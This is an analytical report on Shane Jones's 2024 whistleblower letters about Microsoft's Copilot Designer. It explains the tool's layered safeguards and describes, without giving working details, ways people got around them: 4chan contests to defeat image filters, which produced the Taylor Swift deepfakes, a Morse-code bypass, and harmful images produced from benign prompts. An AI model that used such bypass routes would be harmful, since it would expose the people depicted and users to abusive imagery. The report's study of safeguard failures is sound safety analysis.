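# Shane Jones's whistleblower letters on Microsoft Copilot Designer, March 2024

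## The image generator and its safeguards

On 6 March 2024, Shane Jones, a principal software engineering lead at Microsoft, sent one letter to Lina Khan, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, the US consumer protection and competition agency), and another, *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns* (2024), to a committee of Microsoft's board. He wrote that Copilot Designer, the company's free text-to-image tool, produced harmful pictures, sometimes from harmless requests, while Microsoft promoted it as safe for everyone. The letters drew attention because Jones still worked at the company he was accusing, and because fake explicit images of the singer Taylor Swift, which press reports had linked to a Microsoft image tool, had spread online six weeks earlier.

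The tool's names are confusing. Microsoft launched it in March 2023 as Bing Image Creator. That October, Microsoft moved it to DALL·E 3, the newest text-to-image model from its partner OpenAI, announcing the change in *DALL-E 3 now available in Bing Chat and Bing.com/create, for free!* On 23 January 2024, in an update to *Art and creative writing Copilot AI showcase* (2023), Microsoft noted that the tool was now called Designer. It had already renamed its chatbot from Bing Chat to Copilot in November 2023. Jones called the tool "Copilot Designer". As Neowin's *Microsoft makes another name change* explained, a separate graphics app was already called Microsoft Designer and also used DALL·E 3. "Designer" in a news story from that winter could therefore mean either product.

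### From prompt to picture

DALL·E 3 generates a picture from a user's typed prompt. It uses diffusion, starting from random noise and removing the noise in steps until an image emerges. OpenAI trained it on pairs of images and captions. Many of the captions were long, machine-written descriptions. Aditya Ramesh and colleagues at OpenAI found that such captions made image models follow prompts more closely. When a prompt gives little detail, as "car accident" does, the model has to supply the people, their clothes and everything else from patterns in its training data.

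Safeguards apply before, during and after this process. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), OpenAI's report on the model's risks, testing and protections, describes how the safeguards worked in OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT.

The earliest safeguard is the choice of training data. OpenAI removed the most explicit sexual and violent images, along with some hate symbols, so the model had fewer examples of them to learn from. Its broad filters had removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women, so OpenAI loosened them and relied on narrower filters for graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery. This was a reasonable choice, because the stricter filters would have made the model worse at depicting women. However, milder sexualised images probably stayed in the data, and a habit of adding half-dressed women to unrelated scenes could well come from them.

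The next safeguard is the prompt block, a rule that refuses a request because of its wording before any image is generated. OpenAI used lists of forbidden terms, classifiers (models that sort material into categories) that read the user's message, and ChatGPT's own refusals. These work well when users say plainly what they want but less well when the wording looks innocent, and OpenAI's testers found enough such cases for the company to conclude that it needed several layers of safeguards. A prompt block can do almost nothing about a benign prompt, meaning a request that shows no intent to obtain harmful content. For example, the words "car accident" give no reason for refusal, and a rule that blocked them to prevent harmful images would also block ordinary ones.

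In ChatGPT, a language model also rewrites the request before DALL·E 3 receives it. The rewriting removes the names of public figures, replaces branded objects with generic ones and adds detail about people. The Decoder's *Prompt transformation makes ChatGPT OpenAI's covert moderator for DALL-E 3* called this "a stealth moderation system", which seems fair. The rewriting probably helps with benign prompts too, because a fuller description leaves the image model fewer details to fill in. In one early failure, it put a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman among the citizens of a kingdom of potatoes.

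The last check is the output classifier, a second model that examines the finished image and withholds it if it breaks the rules. Of all the checks that run after training, this is the one that can catch a harmful picture whatever the user typed. OpenAI built one for "racy" images, its term for nudity and sexual content, and published the scores:

- On 64 hard cases, many with only a small offensive area, the first version caught one image and the final version caught 50.
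- On images from an early user trial, the final version caught 93.9% of the racy ones.
- On a further test set it caught 88.1%, and wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless images, down from 22.3% for the first version.

The classifier missed some racy images and wrongly flagged many harmless ones. A stricter setting would catch more racy images but also flag more harmless ones. When the classifier flagged an image, OpenAI's system could send the prompt back to DALL·E 3 with an instruction to avoid racy results, and the user then received a tamer picture instead of a refusal. Racy images that the classifier missed did not go through this step.

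A classifier also finds only the kinds of content that its makers trained it to find. In an internal post attached to his board letter, Jones wrote that Copilot Designer did "a pretty good job" of detecting widespread gun violence and blood. He complained that disturbing pictures of young people with guns still came through.

### One model, two products

Filtering the training data affects the model in every product that uses it. Most of the other safeguards belong to the product built around the model, and Microsoft and OpenAI built different products. OpenAI made roughly the same distinction in a statement to GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site. It described the data filtering, and classifiers that steer the model away from harmful images, as work on the underlying model. It listed "additional safeguards" for ChatGPT and for its API, the interface through which other developers' software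 uses the model.

In its October 2023 announcement, Microsoft described its own moderation system, which removed harmful or inappropriate images, and said it had trained the system to avoid nudity, violence, hate speech and illegal activities. A February 2024 Microsoft support page on the Copilot chatbot also listed classifiers for prompts and responses, standing instructions to the language model, and "prompt enrichment", in which the language model fills out an ambiguous request. Prompt enrichment resembles ChatGPT's rewriting, but Microsoft wrote that Copilot "may" do this in some cases, and users could also reach the image tool through its own homepage rather than the chatbot. Neither OpenAI's system card nor Microsoft's October announcement specified which of OpenAI's checks ran inside the Microsoft tool.

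OpenAI warned that DALL·E 3 could give different results even through its own two routes, ChatGPT and the API, because their protections differed. A test it published gives some idea of how much protections can matter. OpenAI took 500 prompts from its early trial that were likely to produce images of public figures and ran them through the finished system. ChatGPT refused 33.8% of them, the image component refused another 29.0%, and about 0.7% produced a public figure. More than half of the refusals came from ChatGPT, which was not part of Microsoft's tool. The test covered celebrities and politicians rather than sexualised strangers, so it supports the general point that results depend on the protections around the model, but it cannot show exactly how much they mattered in Jones's examples.

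Jones made the same argument to the Associated Press (AP) on the day of his letters. *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery* (O'Brien, 2024) reports that he placed the "core issue" in OpenAI's model but thought ChatGPT users would not get the same harmful outputs. He told the AP by text message that ChatGPT's own safeguards already dealt with many of Copilot Designer's problems. The report contains no side-by-side test, so this is only an informed engineer's judgement. If he was right, the case against Microsoft in particular is stronger, because ChatGPT already had better safeguards and Microsoft would not have needed to wait for OpenAI to retrain DALL·E 3 before improving its own.

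### What OpenAI disclosed in October 2023

OpenAI knew before launch that DALL·E 3 could sexualise people without being asked. One way it looked for such problems was red teaming, which means testing a product by trying to make it fail or produce harmful results. Red teaming can show that a failure is possible, but it is a poor way to estimate how often the failure happens, which is why Microsoft distinguished it from systematic measurement. It also doesn't have to involve a hostile user. In *Making our generative AI products safer for consumers*, Microsoft included scenarios in which ordinary use could lead to harmful outputs.

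OpenAI also measured what share of benign but "potentially leading" prompts produced racy images. It assembled the prompts using its early trial and text that its GPT-4 language model wrote for the purpose. One prompt described a person enjoying a leisurely picnic in the park, with snacks on a checkered blanket. The early model produced an image of a muscular, almost naked man, by The Decoder's description, while the launch version focused on the food. OpenAI saw the problem across genders, but especially in images of women.

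For the launch version, OpenAI reported a rate of 0.7% on prompts chosen to provoke such images. It wrote that the rate had "dropped" to this level but gave no figure for the early model, so outsiders cannot tell how large the improvement was. Because of how the prompts were chosen, the rate for everyday requests should be lower. But OpenAI's evaluations relied on classifiers to judge the results, and a racy image that the classifier missed would presumably have counted as clean.

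When Microsoft announced DALL·E 3, it said its tool had generated over one billion images. In a blog post of 7 February 2024, it put the total at five billion, an increase of about a billion a month. At that volume, even a very low rate of unrequested sexualised images adds up. If the rate were one in 100,000 (an invented figure, for illustration only), the tool would generate about ten thousand such images a month.

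Jones quoted the system card in both letters as evidence that the problem was known and unresolved. The passage supports the claim that it was known, but it describes the early model, and OpenAI explained its remedy immediately afterward. Jones needed his own images to show that the problem remained in Microsoft's Copilot Designer in 2024, because OpenAI wrote the card in 2023 and used examples from ChatGPT.

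### The slogan and the age rating

Jones objected to Microsoft's marketing of the tool as much as to the pictures it produced. Microsoft had advertised Copilot during the Super Bowl on 11 February 2024. Axios' *Microsoft's game-changing Super Bowl ad* (2024) described a 60-second spot in which people list ambitions that others have told them to give up, including one person told they were "too young to change the world". The ad ended with the words "Anyone. Anywhere. Any device."

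The slogan is weak evidence that Microsoft promised safety for children. Windows Central's *Microsoft can't tell you that this is its Super Bowl commercial* took it to mean that Copilot ran on more than Windows and Microsoft hardware, which is the natural reading. The advertisement also promoted Copilot as a whole, with image-making as one of several uses, along with coding and help with studying.

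The age rating is better evidence than the advertisement. According to Jones, Microsoft's Android app was rated "E for Everyone", and he had asked the company to change this to "Mature 17+". Parents check a rating to learn what a child might see. If the app could show a woman in underwear to a child who had typed "car accident", the "Everyone" rating was wrong, whatever the advertisement meant. Jones had also suggested that Microsoft keep the product available and add a warning, a much less drastic step than withdrawing it.

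### The Taylor Swift images

On 24 January 2024, sexually explicit fake images of Taylor Swift spread across X, formerly Twitter. One post stayed up for about 17 hours and drew more than 45 million views. The technology news site 404 Media reported that the images had come from a Telegram group devoted to abusive pictures of women, where they had appeared a day before spreading on X. Platformer's *The Taylor Swift deepfakes are a warning* quoted 404 Media as writing that "at least one tool the group uses" was a free Microsoft image generator.

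That sentence connects the group to a Microsoft tool but does not establish that the tool made these particular images. Coverage soon lost this distinction. Platformer stated that Designer had created them, and the headline of 404 Media's follow-up story, *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift*, also went further than the first report.

Microsoft did not confirm the connection or fully deny it. In a statement quoted in Thurrott's *Microsoft Designer Adds New Safeguards to Block AI-Generated Porn Deepfakes*, the company said that it had been unable to reproduce the images, that its explicit-content filters had been running, and that it had found no evidence "so far" of anyone bypassing them. It strengthened its prompt filters anyway, and 404 Media then confirmed that the loopholes it had reported no longer worked. Microsoft later told VentureBeat that it was still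 investigating. Tighter prompt filters were a sensible response to people deliberately making such images, but they could do little for users who got sexualised images from harmless prompts.

Graphika, a firm that analyses social networks, later traced the Taylor Swift images to the message board 4chan, where users held daily contests to defeat the filters of image generators. Bloomberg's *Taylor Swift Deepfakes Originated From AI Challenge, Report Says* reported that the images appeared on 4chan in early January, then on Telegram, then on X. The contests involved several services, including Microsoft Designer and OpenAI's DALL·E. OpenAI denied that anyone had made the Swift images with ChatGPT or its API, as CBS News' *Fake and graphic images of Taylor Swift started with AI challenge* reported. NBC New York noted a watermark that pointed to a years-old website for fake celebrity nudes, though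 such a watermark may show only who published a picture.

Nobody has publicly established which program made the images. Microsoft might have been able to find out, because it had announced in October 2023 that every picture from Bing Image Creator carried an invisible watermark with the time and date of its creation. The watermark may not have survived repeated copying between platforms, and Microsoft did not say in its statements to 404 Media and VentureBeat whether it had looked for one.

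## Jones's reports inside Microsoft and the company's replies

Jones began testing the image generator in November 2023, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft engineer flags Copilot Designer concerns* (2024), which summarised his interview with CNBC. Around the end of that month he found what he considered a way past some of DALL·E 3's filters. Over the next three months he took this finding, and then a broader complaint, to his managers, Microsoft's security staff, OpenAI, the public, elected officials and his colleagues.

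Jones attached his main letters and an internal post to *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns*, so their full texts are available. Most of what is known about events between these documents comes from his account, which the companies answered with short press statements.

### The December reports

On 1 December 2023 Jones told his managers about the flaw, and they told him to also file it with Report It Now, Microsoft's internal system for security incidents. He got a reply the same day and later gave the text to GeekWire. The responder wrote that the team monitored Microsoft's corporate network and user accounts for cyber threats, and that the report did not seem to affect either. The responder told Jones to send his feedback through OpenAI's website and ended the message with "I am proceeding with case closure."

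The responder had a point, since people who guard a company network can do little about an image model. Microsoft's published rules for outside researchers also supported this position. *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) treated a manipulated AI response as out of scope if only the person who caused it would see it. In security terms, a user who gets a model to show him a gory picture has not attacked anyone. Microsoft asked people to report such cases through the affected product's feedback channels, like any other non-security bug.

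The responder's decision to send Jones only to OpenAI is harder to defend, because Microsoft ran its own image generator on the same model.

Jones submitted the details through OpenAI's website on 9 December and, by his account, heard nothing. On the morning of 14 December he published an open letter on LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns. He addressed it to OpenAI's board members, Bret Taylor, Lawrence Summers and Adam D'Angelo, and to Microsoft, which had an observer on the board. He urged OpenAI to suspend DALL·E 3 immediately in its own products and its API.

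Jones wrote that the flaw still had not been fixed that morning, but he also had broader concerns about DALL·E 3. While studying the flaw, he had concluded that the model could produce images damaging to the mental health of children and of people affected by mass shootings, domestic violence and hate crimes. He thought that adding filters to a dangerous model after training was inadequate, especially filters that "rely on AI to monitor AI". He wanted OpenAI to review the whole process, starting with the training data, and thought it would probably have to retrain the model.

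Jones went public after five days, which is a short wait. Security researchers commonly give a company time to fix a flaw before publishing it, and Microsoft asks this of people who report flaws in its products. However, Jones's letter did not explain how his technique worked, so readers could not copy it from the letter. He also stated that the opinions were his own, not Microsoft's.

### The deleted letter

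Jones told his superiors about the LinkedIn letter soon after he posted it. His manager then told him that Microsoft's legal department, Corporate, External, and Legal Affairs (CELA), demanded that he delete it immediately and would email its justification very soon. Jones deleted the letter. He says the email never came, although he repeatedly asked for an explanation over the following month and offered to help fix the flaw. In March he told Microsoft's board that CELA still refused to communicate with him directly.

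This account of the demand depends on Jones's report of what his manager told him. Jones produced no message from CELA and, if his account is right, he had none to produce. Microsoft did not mention the deletion in the statements that GeekWire published in January or that TechTarget's *Microsoft whistleblower, OpenAI, the NYT, and ethical AI* published in March. Jones's account is probably accurate on this point, because Microsoft could easily have denied the demand if it had never happened.

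CELA's reasons are unknown. A company might well object when an employee publicly urges its closest partner to withdraw a product or discloses an unfixed flaw. Jones suspected Microsoft wanted to avoid bad press. He also told the board he did not know whether Microsoft had passed his letter to OpenAI's directors.

### The January letter and the "no bypass" replies

On 30 January 2024, six days after the fake Taylor Swift images spread on X, Jones wrote to US senators Patty Murray and Maria Cantwell, Representative Adam Smith, and Washington state attorney general Bob Ferguson. He called the Swift images an example of the abuse he had worried about, and wrote that Microsoft had known about the vulnerabilities. He did not claim that the people who made the images had used his technique.

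Jones asked the officials to look into DALL·E 3 and similar tools and how the companies selling them handled the risks. He also proposed a government system for reporting and tracking AI risks, with protection from retaliation for employees who raised concerns. He confirmed to GeekWire, which had obtained the letter, that he considered himself a whistleblower and would seek legal protection as one if necessary.

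In response to GeekWire's story, Microsoft said it had investigated and that Jones's techniques had not bypassed the safety filters of any of its image generators. OpenAI replied that it had investigated immediately and that the technique "does not bypass our safety systems". Neither company described the technique or the tests it had run, and Jones did not describe the technique in his letters, so outsiders cannot tell who was right.

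Jones and the companies may have been describing the same thing differently. Jones claimed to have got past "some of the guardrails", while the companies spoke of their safety systems as a whole. If his wording got past a prompt block, and the output classifier then allowed the picture because it fell within the rules, he could call that a bypass and the companies could deny it. The companies might also have tested the technique after a change to their filters, although Jones evidently thought the flaw was still open, because he offered that evening to help OpenAI fix it. It is also possible that Jones was mistaken.

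His later record counts a little in his favour. *Shane Jones*, a case study by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), reports that OpenAI later met him to discuss his concerns. OpenAI also thanked him publicly for a different discovery, that the system generated images from Morse code requests it would have refused in English. That discovery shows that he could find a real way around the filters, but not that his December technique worked.

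OpenAI's statement is compatible with Jones's complaint that it never answered him, since a company can investigate a report without replying to the person who sent it. The report OpenAI meant may have been the form Jones submitted on 9 December or a message from Microsoft. Microsoft said in its statement that "one of our senior product leaders" had also shared Jones's feedback with OpenAI, but it did not say when.

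The companies' statements conflicted more directly with Jones's account of his use of internal channels. Microsoft said it had recommended that he use its "robust internal reporting channels" so that it could test his concerns before he escalated them publicly. A reader would naturally conclude that he had skipped them. Jones released the text of the Report It Now reply that same evening in response.

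The evidence favours Jones's account that he used an internal channel and that the person who responded referred him to OpenAI. In its updated statement, Microsoft said it had encouraged him to use OpenAI's reporting channels because his report concerned an OpenAI product, which matches the instruction in the message he released.

Microsoft also told GeekWire that it was "connecting with this colleague" about any remaining concerns. Jones said nobody from Microsoft had contacted him about them by five o'clock that afternoon.

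### From a filter bypass to ordinary prompts

Jones told O'Brien of the AP that he had met with staff of the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation in February. He gave them documents that he later offered to Microsoft's board.

On 14 February, Jones published a post headed "Copilot Designer Generating Harmful Content" on Viva Engage, Microsoft's workplace social network, in a community called Senior Leader Connection. He called on Microsoft to withdraw the tool temporarily while it fixed "systemic problems". He quoted the company's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who had said "we have to act" when NBC asked about the Swift deepfakes.

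Jones later told the board that the post had received more than 70,000 views, a number Microsoft has not confirmed. He reported no demand to delete this post, although it criticised a Microsoft product more directly than the LinkedIn letter had. This is weak evidence that the legal department's concern in December was publicity.

In December he had warned about a technique that mattered mainly for people who wanted violent images and knew how to ask for them, but by February his complaint had changed. His leading example in the February post was the prompt "car accident", which had produced pictures of women in underwear or lingerie around a car. He also wrote that the prompt "pro choice" routinely produced insensitive or alarming images. Some of his other examples were less innocent, including a request for teenagers "playing assassins" with assault rifles, which he said the tool should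 have refused.

The "no bypass" reply does not address the "car accident" images, because a user who types those two words is not trying to bypass anything. Microsoft and OpenAI could have been right about the December technique, and Copilot Designer could still have behaved as Jones described in February.

In fairness, the companies made those statements two weeks before the post, in answer to a different claim. Microsoft had less excuse in March. Its statement to TechTarget referred to "safety bypasses or concerns" that might affect its services and again recommended the internal channels, but did not address whether the prompt "car accident" really produced sexualised women, or how often.

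The change also made it harder for Microsoft to refer Jones to OpenAI. In December the company could argue that a flaw in DALL·E 3 was OpenAI's to fix. By February he was complaining about images that came from Microsoft's own tool and carried Microsoft's watermark, and he was asking the company to withdraw the tool. Microsoft decided whether to keep offering the tool and what to tell its users, whatever the underlying cause of the problem.

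It is unclear when Microsoft first learned of the problem with ordinary prompts. In the February post, Jones wrote that he had already shared the "car accident" images with the Office of Responsible AI, the Microsoft unit that sets the company's AI rules and receives concerns about them, but he did not say when.

### Five inboxes and a security desk

Jones described his dealings with Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI in *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns*. Employees could send questions or concerns to an email address that forwarded messages to five people. Senders received no tracking number, there was no known deadline for a reply, and nobody appeared to monitor the address around the clock. Jones knew of no system at Microsoft for tracking responsible AI reports from arrival to resolution. He also wrote that a senior leader for Copilot Designer had told him that the office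 did not forward reports about the product to the product's team.

These claims are not equally well supported. Jones had used the address several times, and any employee could probably have checked where it led. The claim about forwarding is second-hand, from a leader he did not name. It is also the most serious, because without forwarding, the engineers who could fix the tool might never see a report. Microsoft repeatedly called its channels "robust" but gave no response times or case numbers that would address his claims.

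Jones wanted Microsoft to copy the way it handled security incidents. Under the current version of Microsoft's *Report an issue and submission guidelines*, outside researchers can expect a reply within one business day. If the report describes a real vulnerability, it gets a case number and a case manager, and the researcher can follow its status online while engineers assess the problem and prepare a fix. Microsoft trains its own staff in security when they join and every year afterwards, including how to recognise an incident and whom to tell.

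The security process was better organised than the email alias Jones described, but a few of his criticisms need qualifying. The staff who receive outside vulnerability reports also work ordinary business hours, although Microsoft keeps other security teams on call at all times. Microsoft did train its employees in responsible AI. According to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report*, 99 percent had completed a module on it by the end of 2023, but that figure doesn't show whether the module taught them how to report a harmful picture.

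Jones's first report shows a more basic limit of the security model. Through Report It Now, he promptly received a clear decision that the problem belonged to someone else. A faster system for AI reports would have helped him only if Microsoft had also made someone responsible for acting on them. In the winter of 2023–24, its security rules directed people reporting harmful images to product feedback. The Office of Responsible AI accepted their emails but, if the unnamed leader was right, did not pass them to the product team.

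Microsoft has since widened both routes. It now lists sexual content and incitement to violence among the AI problems that its security response centre may investigate. The sexual category covers violence, exploitation and "graphic sexual material", so an image of a woman in underwear beside a wrecked car might still fall outside it. GeekWire reported that in November 2025, after protests over the Israeli military's use of its technology, the company gave employees a new channel for concerns about how it develops and deploys its products. Microsoft did not attribute either change to Jones.

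### The meetings and the red-team question

Microsoft said it had arranged meetings for Jones with the product's leaders and with employees who worked on responsible AI, according to TechTarget. Jones partly confirmed this, telling the board that he had met senior managers responsible for Copilot Designer. Microsoft did not say when the meetings took place, so his complaint in January that nobody had contacted him may also have been accurate. The two sides disagreed about whether the meetings had achieved anything. Jones wrote that Microsoft had neither withdrawn the tool nor added the warnings he wanted.

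Microsoft also said it had encouraged him to create an anonymous ID, which he agreed to share, so that the product team could examine his prompts and the resulting images. The request was sensible because an image generator can produce a different picture each time it receives the same prompt, so engineers need to see both failed and successful attempts to judge how common a problem is. Jones did not mention the ID in his letters, and Microsoft did not say whether the team had received it or what the team had found.

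In the same round of statements, Microsoft stressed that it had dedicated red teams and that Jones did not belong to any of them, as Axios' *Whistleblowers call out AI's flaws* also reported. Press coverage had made his role unclear. Windows Central's *Demons, Darth Vader mutilating babies, and sexualized women next to car crashes* called him "a red teamer for Copilot" but noted that he did not work on Copilot directly. CNN's *A Microsoft employee warns that the company's AI tool can generate offensive images* reported that he "works on" red teaming.

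Jones did red teaming on his own initiative, not as part of his job. He wrote of "my own personal red teaming work" in the February post and of "personal research" in the board letter. O'Brien's *Microsoft engineer sounds alarm on AI image-generator to US officials* describes him as an engineering lead whose job involved AI products for Microsoft's retail customers. Microsoft's denial therefore contradicts some of the coverage but nothing in his letters.

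His job title doesn't affect whether the pictures were real, since any user could type the same words into the tool. It may help explain why his reports had so much trouble getting through the company, because an official red team would presumably have had an established way to send its findings to the product's engineers. His position also limited what he could prove. He collected more than 200 worrying images but did not say how many prompts he had tried, so the images can't be used to calculate a failure rate. Microsoft was in a far better position to measure one, but its replies to the press included no figure.

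## The letters of 6 March and the tests of their claims

Jones wrote to the FTC, which could warn the public about a product, and to Microsoft's directors, who could investigate their own managers. He gave the directors a copy of the FTC letter and, as CNN reported, also posted it on LinkedIn, where he had posted and then deleted his December letter.

### What Jones asked of the FTC

Jones told the FTC that Microsoft was marketing Copilot Designer as safe for everyone, "including children of any age", while it knew that the tool produced harmful images. His main complaint was that the tool carried no warning, so parents and teachers might recommend it for a school project without knowing what it could produce.

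Jones asked the FTC for fairly little. He wanted it to help educate the public, especially parents and teachers, and hoped it would work with companies to make AI safer and disclose risks more prominently. The FTC can take companies to court over deceptive marketing, but Jones did not request an investigation, a penalty or a ban. Higgins, in *Microsoft AI engineer raises concerns over image generation tech*, wrote that Jones had "filed a complaint", which makes the letter sound more like a legal action than it was. O'Brien reported that the FTC confirmed receiving the letter and declined to comment further.

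The letter contained little evidence. Jones gave one prompt, "car accident", and wrote that the tool tended to "randomly include" a sexualised woman in some of the pictures. He also listed political bias, underage drinking and drug use, misuse of trademarks and copyrights, conspiracy theories, and religion, but gave no examples. The letter included no pictures, and although Jones offered to provide more details, he did not mention his collection of images.

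### What he asked of Microsoft's directors

Jones addressed *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns* to the board's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee, whose members were Penny Pritzker (the chair), Reid Hoffman, John W. Stanton and Emma Walmsley. He asked them for:

- an independent investigation into whether CELA, the legal department, had interfered with OpenAI's board by demanding that he delete his December letter;
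- an independent investigation into managers' decisions to keep marketing AI products without telling consumers about known risks;
- an independent review of how Microsoft handled reports of AI incidents and trained its staff to deal with them.

The accusation of interference is the hardest to support. Jones noted that OpenAI's charter said its "primary fiduciary duty" was to humanity, and saw a conflict between that duty and Microsoft's commercial goals. By his own account, though, CELA had demanded only that he delete a public post. He did not write that anyone had forbidden him to send the same text to OpenAI's directors privately. An investigation would still have been useful, because the committee could have found out why CELA made the demand and whether Microsoft had passed the letter on.

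Jones had stronger evidence for his request about marketing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed the risk of unrequested sexual images, and Jones had reported examples from Microsoft's own tool. The directors could have asked what the managers knew and why the managers had decided against a warning. Jones based his request about incident reports on his own experience with Microsoft's reporting channels.

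O'Brien reported that Jones's letter to Microsoft urged the company to withdraw the product, but withdrawal was not among his three requests. Jones had called for it in his February post, which he attached to the board letter. In the letter he only hinted at it, by praising Google for suspending its Gemini chatbot's pictures of people after complaints about them.

### Which harms appear where

News reports tended to merge the letters with the February post and Jones's interview with CNBC, the first outlet to report the story, although the documents differ a good deal.

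| Harm | FTC letter | Board letter | February post | CNBC, as other outlets describe it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexualised women | Yes, from "car accident" | Yes, no prompt given | Yes, from "car accident" | Yes |
| Hostile images about abortion | Perhaps, under "political bias" | No | Yes, from "pro choice" | Yes, in detail |
| Teenagers with assault rifles | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Underage drinking and drug use | Listed, no example | No | No | Yes, from "teenagers 420 party" |
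| Copyright or trademark misuse | Listed, no example | No | No | Yes, with Disney characters |
| Conspiracy theories and religion | Listed, no example | No | No | No example |

Jones did not list violence in the FTC letter. Higgins placed the assault-rifle prompt in "his letter", but it comes from the February post. The images of demons, Darth Vader and Elsa that featured heavily in the coverage appear in none of the three documents. The public evidence for those images is what CNBC saw or made.

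### What people typed and what came out

Jones sent the committee a link to his archive of more than 200 "concerning images". He did not say how many attempts he made, so the failure rate is unknown. Two hundred bad pictures would be 20% of 1,000 attempts but 0.2% of 100,000. His wording suggests that the rate varied by prompt. He wrote that "car accident" produced sexualised women in "some" pictures, that "pro choice" "routinely" produced insensitive or alarming ones, and that the assault-rifle prompt produced "endless" images. CNN's summary, that the tool "frequently" produced potentially offensive images, is closer to his description of the "pro choice" results than of the "car accident" results.

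The fullest descriptions of the "pro choice" images come from CNBC. Higgins quoted its report, which described a sharp-toothed demon about to eat an infant, Darth Vader with a lightsaber beside "mutated infants", and a drill-like device labelled "pro choice" being used on a baby. Windows Central changed "mutated infants" to "mutilated children", and its headline presented Darth Vader as the one mutilating them. Higgins's direct quotation is safer to rely on.

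CNBC's own tests could have been the best evidence, because Jones had no part in them, but other outlets described them loosely. Nover wrote in *Troubling images plague Microsoft's Copilot* that CNBC had "replicated the results". Windows Central reported that CNBC had generated "similar images". Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft engineer begs FTC to stop Copilot's offensive image generator* was more careful, writing that CNBC had either seen the images from Jones or created them itself. None of these accounts gives the prompts CNBC ran, the number of attempts or the share of harmless results. They support the claim that others could get harmful pictures from the tool, but they don't establish that anyone besides Jones got a sexualised woman from "car accident".

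The Tom's Hardware article, an opinion piece by its editor Avram Piltch, also reported new tests. Piltch typed "Jewish boss" several times and got images almost entirely of ultra-Orthodox men with beards and black hats, many of them comical or menacing. Some were playing with money. One had pointed ears and an evil grin and sat with a monkey and a bunch of bananas. When Piltch typed "Elsa-branded pistol", he got a gun decorated with snowflakes, a reference to the Disney film *Frozen*.

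Piltch gave no count and reported no results for comparison prompts such as "boss" or "Catholic boss". Those would show whether the tool put every religious group in traditional dress or treated Jewish people differently. The pictures of grinning men with money are antisemitic even without that comparison. They confirm that Copilot Designer could turn a neutral phrase into a hostile stereotype, which is close to what Jones claimed about "pro choice", but they don't test his claim about "car accident".

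In January 2024, Piltch had compared several image generators and found that Microsoft's had fewer guardrails than some competitors. It readily drew Mickey Mouse and Darth Vader smoking or taking drugs. Of the published tests, this comparison is the closest to a control, although it looked at images of famous characters rather than sexualised images of unnamed people.

Jones's main example would have been easy to test properly. Someone could have run the prompt "car accident" a few hundred times in Copilot Designer and counted the images with sexualised people, then done the same with "traffic jam" in Copilot Designer and "car accident" in ChatGPT. The first count would have given a failure rate. The comparisons would have shown whether the problem was specific to car crashes and whether ChatGPT's safeguards worked better, as Jones believed.

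### Different failures, different remedies

A user who types "car accident" has done nothing wrong and cannot avoid the failure by choosing better words. Blocking the phrase would mostly stop ordinary requests, so Microsoft would have to act later in the process. It could expand the prompt into a fuller description or check the finished picture. Ideally, the check would compare the picture with the request, because a woman in underwear may be unremarkable in an underwear advertisement but out of place beside a wrecked car. Retraining the model might fix the cause, but that was OpenAI's job. A product warning also makes sense, since users cannot anticipate this kind of failure.

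The "pro choice" images are harder to explain, because the phrase names a political position and the model has to generate a scene that the prompt doesn't describe. It may have been trained on campaign images by opponents of abortion, which would help explain the infants, but outsiders could not inspect the training data. Jones told CNBC, in a remark that Higgins quoted, that the model's lack of limits had given him an insight into the data and "the lack of cleaning" of it. He was guessing about the data, which OpenAI had filtered to some extent, and an image model can put a demon and a baby together without having been trained on such a picture.

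An output classifier trained to find nudity and blood might let a cartoon demon through, because much of the offence comes from pairing the demon with the phrase "pro choice". To find this kind of problem, a developer has to compare the results of matched prompts, such as "pro choice" and "pro life". Jones's examples support his complaint that the tool demonised one position, but he reported only "pro choice", so readers cannot tell whether it treated the opposing position any better. One remedy is to rewrite the prompt as a neutral scene, such as people holding signs at a rally. Blocking the phrase is quicker but would also stop a student illustrating a civics project, and blocking the word "Jewish" would be much worse.

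With "teenagers 420 party", the user got roughly what they asked for, because "420" is slang for cannabis. The same is true of the teenagers "playing assassins" with assault rifles and of the Elsa pistol. Blocking prompts is a suitable fix for requests worded this plainly. The real disagreement is over policy, specifically whether a tool open to children should draw teenagers taking drugs for anyone who asks. A company might allow some of these pictures for adults, and the age rating would then matter a great deal. These pictures are weak evidence for the main example in the FTC letter, which was about harmful content that the user had not requested.

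### Disney characters and copyright

In his CNBC interview, Jones named Elsa, Snow White, Mickey Mouse and Star Wars characters, according to Higgins. Tom's Hardware reported that the images CNBC had seen or made included Elsa on a handgun, a Snow White vape and a Star Wars beer can. Jones thought the images suggested that "a more substantial guardrail" than the one for copyrighted characters had failed. His suspicion was reasonable, because famous characters are an obvious thing to filter and their appearance on guns cast doubt on the filters for less obvious content.

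The pictures showed less about copyright infringement. US law protects sufficiently distinctive characters as well as the films they appear in, so a recognisable Elsa was evidence that the tool could reproduce protected material, and it suggested that OpenAI had trained the model on pictures of her. It could not settle whether that training was fair use, the US exception that permits some unlicensed copying, or whether Microsoft, OpenAI or the user was responsible for the image. Piltch's January tests were stronger evidence on responsibility, because the prompts "video game plumber" and "animated toys" had produced copyrighted characters that the user had not named.

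On 4 March 2024, two days before the letters, Microsoft asked a court to dismiss parts of *The New York Times*' lawsuit over language models. It compared the models to videocassette recorders and argued that the newspaper had not shown how Microsoft encouraged users to infringe copyright, TechTarget reported.

Piltch wrote in March 2024 that, to his knowledge, no major film studio had sued an AI company. By September 2025, major studios had filed three such lawsuits, according to Bloomberg Law's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* (2025). The lawsuits targeted the image company Midjourney and MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the video and image generator Hailuo AI, and focused on what users could make with the tools. None was against Microsoft or OpenAI. Disney instead agreed to license characters to OpenAI for its video generator, Sora. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI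 Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) reported that the two companies began winding down that partnership in March 2026, when OpenAI announced the end of Sora.

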